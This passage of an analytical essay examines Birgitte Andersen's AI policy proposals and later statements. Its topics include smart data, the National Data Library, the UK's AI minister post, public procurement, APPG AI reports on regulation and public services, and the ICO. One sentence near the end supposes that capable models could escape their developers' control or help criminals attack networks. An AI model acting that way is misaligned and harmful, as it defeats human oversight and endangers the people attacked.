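The main change in data-sharing law is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It gives the government powers to set up "smart data" schemes, and ministers have committed £36 million to developing them, according to the one-year review of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). A customer might use such a scheme to send their energy records to a price comparison service. Andersen also wanted data to move between organisations under agreed rules. But smart data schemes let customers decide whether to share their data, whereas Andersen's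 fair use principle would let others use it without asking, and her driverless-car rule would give the user no choice.

The National Data Library sounds closer to the shared platform she described, and the government gave it over £100 million in 2025. So far it is mainly an improved catalogue. The minister Stephanie Peacock told MPs, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), that it lists more than 46,000 datasets and has over 80 new pages that collect data on common topics. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) explained in *The National Data Library* that the library links to data on other organisations' sites and does not hold it centrally. Their team had removed 60,818 broken links, and the share of links that fail had fallen from over 30% to about 7%.

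This is useful work, but it concerns data that public bodies already publish. In her slides, Andersen called for opening personal and business data as well. The Health Data Research Service, which deals with much more sensitive material, is meant to give researchers a single, secure way to access health records. The government and the Wellcome charity have committed up to £600 million to it.

### A minister, a customer and an audit

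Andersen wanted the state to promote AI actively but be slow to add new rules. In evidence to the Lords, the Big Innovation Centre advised the government to quickly gather facts about AI's effects before regulating. It suggested copying the European Parliament, which in 2016 had identified 39 EU laws and other documents that might need revision.

In the City A.M. article, Andersen regretted that the Industrial Strategy fell short of "our call for a minister for AI". The parliamentary group made creating this post its one key recommendation for 2017. It wanted the minister to sit in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and to coordinate the new AI bodies, spread AI through public services and "keep public faith high". The last two tasks could conflict, because a minister responsible for getting AI into hospitals is badly placed to tell the public when it has failed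 in one.

The first minister with AI in his title was Viscount Camrose, a junior minister appointed in March 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Kanishka Narayan a more senior post and made him the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. The Cabinet Office and the business department share the post. Narayan's official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists AI strategy and public sector adoption among his Cabinet Office duties.

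This is very close to what the group had asked for more than eight years earlier. But AI had become far more important in the meantime, which is reason enough to appoint a minister, so the group and Andersen did not necessarily bring it about. The government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, compares the minister's new AI Taskforce to the one that bought Covid vaccines and mentions neither Andersen nor the group.

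Andersen also wanted public services to be among the first big customers for AI. A young company with a new diagnostic tool may struggle to find buyers, because hospitals prefer products that others have tried. One large health service could give it revenue and a record of results, which would help it sell abroad. In her words, health, energy, finance and social housing could "create markets at scale". Early mistakes could waste public money and harm patients.

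Governments have since taken up this approach. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* review describes an ambition for government to be a "great customer", particularly to start-ups, and reports that AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Burnham has promised to use public procurement to support British industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. But the idea was not Andersen's alone, since governments were using their purchases to support new industries long before AI.

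Her last proposal, a national innovation audit, came from her older work on innovation. She thought official statistics were designed for an economy based on factories. Her centre gave the Lords the example of an energy company that helps its customers use less electricity. The customers are better off, but a measure based on electricity sold makes the company look less productive. This is a fair criticism of some measures, but she exaggerated when she called the country's economic numbers "wrong or useless", since the national accounts already counted spending on software and research as investment.

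*A National Innovation Audit* (2017) describes the centre's project, which would combine public and private data on one platform and show in real time what each part of the country was good at. The paper divides a regional economy into eight "systems", including start-ups, skilled people, transport and links with other countries. The data would come from sources including tax and company records, patents, universities, travel and Twitter, and users could look at anything from one postcode to the whole country. Andersen borrowed the approach from China, where she had visited six regions.

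She also had a business interest in the idea. In the article she wrote that the country needed such a platform and that her centre had set one up, and in the conference piece she invited public bodies, property developers and investors to get in touch. The centre's evidence to the Lords, written three months before the article, described the audit as still "under development and implementation". In her press statement she also wanted every street, business, house and person to be "AI ready by 2025", but she did not explain what that would mean for a street.

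Her complaint about missing data has held up better than that deadline. In March 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found "major shortfalls" in how the government tracks its support for innovation around the country, according to WiredGov's *Government agrees to improve tracking of regional innovation* (2026). The government's Innovation Clusters Map does combine data on research, business activity, investment and skills. In its reply, which the committee published in *Flying Blind* (2026), the government said the map's next update, due that autumn, would be the first to let officials follow priority clusters from year to year. It also warned that collecting better data takes time and money and can burden the businesses that supply it. Andersen had not mentioned these drawbacks in her case for the audit.

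## What has she said since about regulation, privacy and public services?

Few later sources record Andersen's own views on AI policy. The main ones are a set of slides from the Covid period, a BBC interview in 2021 and a short speech in 2025. Her name also appears in many APPG AI reports, but usually as rapporteur or as the secretariat's contact.

### Four partners and a watchdog

The slides for her talk *The AI Revolution and Me?* are undated but discuss Covid-19 contact tracing, so she made them in 2020 or later. They cover schools, face recognition, health, company decisions and smart cities. She described an innovation ecosystem for AI with four groups of "users and co-producers": an "enterprising state" (a phrase from her 2011 essay with Hutton), business and finance, universities and research institutions, and civil society, which she explained as "us".

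She called this a quadruple helix. Scholars of innovation had long written about a triple helix of universities, industry and government, and some later added the public. In the case of software that marks schoolwork, a university might develop the method, a company sell it and an education ministry buy it. Including the public would give teachers and parents a say in what the software assesses. Andersen wanted teachers to help shape such tools because she thought it would build trust. But the quadruple helix is only a description of who should take part, with no way to settle a dispute between teachers who reject automated marking and a company that has already sold it.

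She proposed more oversight in the slides than in her 2017 article. She wanted a watchdog for face recognition, regular audits of the AI that companies use in investment and accounting, and an independent body to oversee public health measures that rely on data. She did not say who would appoint these bodies or what powers they would have. Her only comment on software that is supposed to read emotions was a question mark.

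Her health proposals don't fit together well. She thought it "paramount" for the public to trust that their data would stay anonymous, but she also proposed AI surveillance and blockchain-based contact tracing. Contact tracing has to reach the specific people who were near someone infectious. Phone apps can do this without giving the government anyone's name, so tracing and anonymity can be compatible. Blockchain makes them harder to combine because its records are shared and hard to alter, and people may later have a right to have their health data erased.

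### The Facebook interview

On 25 October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal documents, gave evidence to the UK Parliament about a planned online safety law. BBC World interviewed Andersen about it, and her centre published her answers in *Insights on Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen ahead of major new UK laws*.

When the BBC asked whether Facebook put profit before people, Andersen answered that Facebook and YouTube had used AI and big data to run "psychology experiments on the population" on an unprecedented scale. Their systems were designed to keep people on the site for as long as possible, and sensational material did that best. She thought the business model "was not vicious" but led to online abuse and lower wellbeing.

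This is hard to reconcile with her 2017 claim that technology is essentially neutral. A feed designed to hold attention will favour an angry post over a dull one, whoever is using it and whether or not anyone wanted more anger. Andersen had come close to Winner's view that a design can itself favour some outcomes, though she did not say she had changed her mind.

She was less convincing on the remedy. When asked why Facebook's conduct mattered if it was legal, she replied that companies should act with integrity as well as obey the law. For example, she said, a bank should not trick customers into debt. But a company that stops promoting sensational posts may lose advertising to a competitor that keeps promoting them, and this kind of problem is a common reason to pass a law. She thought countries should govern the internet through their own institutions, including those for data and competition,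 but she proposed no particular rule. She also accepted too readily that Facebook had broken no law. One of her examples of its failings was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over which the UK's data protection regulator had fined the company £500,000 in 2018.

The centre's website lists other BBC World appearances, including one on automation at work, but not what she said in them.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

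The UK has no single AI regulator. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees its use of personal data. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, by 2022 the government had told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government set out the policy in a 2023 white paper.

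The parliamentary group discussed the AI white paper twice. APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) lists George Farrer, not Andersen, as the rapporteur in June 2023. The group returned to the subject in February 2024 because the government had just responded to its consultation in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The technology minister Saqib Bhatti defended the policy in person. He promised regulators £10 million to improve their expertise and expected them to publish their plans by the end of April. He accepted that the most capable systems would eventually need binding rules, but thought that imposing them at that stage could derail innovation.

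Clement-Jones asked how the government could rely on a voluntary system in which regulators merely outlined their intentions. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, wanted strict duties of transparency and accountability for organisations, which he thought would leave engineers free to innovate. Zoe Webster, BT's AI director, complained that suppliers struggled to answer basic questions about the systems they were trying to sell her, and supported mandatory reporting. BT had a seat on the group's advisory board and paid the centre the following year, so the companies around the group do not always ask for lighter rules. (As a buyer, BT would also benefit from rules on its suppliers.)

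APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) lists Andersen only as the secretariat's contact and includes no remarks by her, so her view of this central dispute remains unknown.

### Public services and the rapporteur's summary

In January 2025 APPG AI, with Andersen as rapporteur, asked where AI could make government and welfare more efficient and where people should still make the decisions. Its *AI & Government* (2025) contains ten sets of action points for policymakers but no speech by her.

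The witnesses differed in how much they wanted to automate. Morgan Rees of the consultancy Capgemini described a foreign country that had used AI to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial images, worth nearly €100 million in tax. He suggested that the next systems could start legal proceedings automatically. Cosmina Dorobantu, also of the Alan Turing Institute, was more cautious. She told the group that officials dream of automating entire processes, but that such projects tend to be badly designed and provoke a backlash. She advised officials to divide a passport application into small steps, such as checking the photograph. Her team estimates that central government completes about a billion such steps a year, and that 120 million of them are well suited to AI.

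The action points omit this distinction. They recommend automating "passport applications and benefit eligibility checks", which is close to what Dorobantu had warned against. Another point would prevent AI from making final decisions on welfare, but that may not help a claimant if a wrong eligibility check stops the case before it reaches an official. It is fair to criticise Andersen, as rapporteur, for the wording, but the wording does not show that she favours automating benefits.

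The summary also relies too much on a supplier's figures. Rachel Astall of Beam, a social enterprise whose software drafts social workers' notes, said it saves each user more than eight hours a week. For 100,000 workers, she put the saving at over £40 million a week and 7,500 years of time every year. The report converted the weekly sum to about £2 billion a year. But eight hours a week for 100,000 people comes to fewer than 5,000 calendar years or more than 20,000 working years, so it is unclear where 7,500 came from. Councils also don't save cash unless they employ fewer people. Astall's better argument was that some clients felt their social worker was listening instead of taking notes.

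One recommendation does resemble Andersen's earlier views. The action points would make it easier for start-ups to win public contracts, and in 2017 she wanted public services to be early customers for AI. However, the recommendation could have come entirely from Astall and Jon Atkin, who had both asked for fairer competition. Atkin's company, Favom, was paying the centre at the time and has a sister company that helps small firms bid for public work.

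In March 2025 the group held a meeting with the International Association of Privacy Professionals on how organisations can cope with overlapping digital laws, and whether they need more specialists in AI governance. The association trains and certifies such specialists, so it had an interest in the answer. Andersen was again the rapporteur. Her summary of the discussion in APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025) mentions gaps in UK governance. It also raises the questions of whether there should be a "statutory requirement to govern AI" and which regulator would be responsible, but does not answer them.

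Janine McKelvey, BT's general counsel for data, AI and security, found the risk levels in the EU's AI Act a helpful framework for BT's own controls. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. She thought the UK's looser principles encouraged innovation, but she wanted businesses to have a clearer idea of good practice.

The report is a poor record of another speaker's view of the Act. It says that Isabelle Roccia, who runs the association's European work, mentioned "AIX" while discussing EU legislation, and a note in brackets explains the term as a series of Unix operating systems. She almost certainly said "AI Act". The secretariat labelled the document a "creative transcript", so its exact wording needs to be treated with care.

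### Privacy as a source of trust

Andersen's clearest recent statement is her closing speech at a breakfast with the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, on 5 June 2025. Edwards launched the ICO's AI and biometrics strategy there that day, which confirms the date in the event details. The introduction to APPG AI's report wrongly gives 12 May. Biometrics are measurements of the body, such as a face or fingerprint, that can identify a person. In the strategy, the ICO promised a statutory code of practice on AI and closer oversight of police face recognition.

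The event's question was how privacy can "power the AI revolution". Andersen answered that people who feel protected are willing to share their data, including the biometric data she considered critical to AI, so privacy is not a barrier to progress. She described the ICO as "an architect of trust" as well as an enforcer, and expected companies to adopt AI faster because of its work.

Nobody openly disagreed. Tamara Quinn of Osborne Clarke warned against excessive burdens on business, and Amit Kumar of Santander wanted regulation to focus on particular uses. Clement-Jones had already told the audience that privacy was "not a barrier", so Andersen was partly repeating the morning's theme. She was also thanking her guests as the organiser, so she was unlikely to argue with them.

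She still argues, as she did in 2017, that protection creates trust and trust produces data. Her 2017 proposals would often have made permission unnecessary, but in 2025 she praised the ICO for setting standards on consent. She may have changed her mind, or she may have been being polite to the regulator.

Her claim that privacy and innovation "are not in conflict" is the weak point in her argument. At the same event, Jonny Hoyle, a social worker at North Yorkshire Council, gave an example where they can conflict. AI could map the people around a child in care and find a relative able to offer a home. But it would have to use information about relatives who may never have agreed, and it might wrongly mark one of them as a danger. A strict privacy rule would prevent some of these maps, including some that would have helped a child. Privacy should sometimes be a barrier, because a rule that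 never stopped anyone from using data would not protect anyone.

Lewis Keating of Deloitte cited his firm's finding that only half of citizens trust organisations to use AI responsibly. This supports Andersen's view that trust is scarce, but it does not prove that more privacy would raise trust. People may also distrust AI because it makes mistakes or threatens their jobs.

The most distinctive part of her speech was about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. She expected their use in everyday decisions, from healthcare to education, to affect society more than any other development in AI. She said they "shape narratives, influence choices, and alter behaviour", and that the real question is whom AI serves and whether it fits democratic values. This extends her worry about Facebook and moves her further from the idea that technology is neutral. She did not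 propose a rule to address this influence.

### An AI law and the most capable models

Andersen has no known public position on a general AI law, the EU's AI Act or the safety of the most capable models. Her 2025 speech comes closest to addressing model safety, but she was talking about influence on people's choices, not about models that could escape their developers' control or help criminals attack computer networks. She may have discussed these subjects in talks that have no transcript. Her preface to the January 2026 report is her only known statement on AI policy from late 2025 or 2026.

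The government had promised a bill to make AI companies' voluntary commitments binding and expected to publish it in late 2024, but no draft had appeared by June 2026, according to the law firm RPC's guide *UK AI regulation* (2026). That month Lord Holmes, who had attended the group's March 2025 meeting, told the Lords that the country needed a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Hansard, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). In September the prime minister said he would use the UK's G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

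APPG AI's 2026–27 brochure, *Introducing the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI*, covers many of these issues. Its questions include how to "evaluate, align, and safely deploy" increasingly general AI, and who is accountable when AI agents act. The questions for a meeting on technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers, include whether the UK's approach is "too vague" and what the country could learn from the "more prescriptive" EU Act. The wording hints at some sympathy for firmer rules, but the programme is unsigned, and whoever wrote the questions may just have wanted a lively meeting.

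Others in the group have been more open about their views. Gardner, its co-chair, wrote a chapter for the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) on why assurance and auditing must be central to AI leadership. Oliver Ritchie of the Future of Life Institute, who sits on the advisory board, goes much further in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that if engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the government would regulate its design as well as its use. Andersen has good reason to be more reserved, because she heads a secretariat that serves several parties, but she was less reserved in 2017, when she publicly called for an AI minister. Her data charter dealt only with how organisations use data, and she has not said whether she would now support rules for the models themselves.
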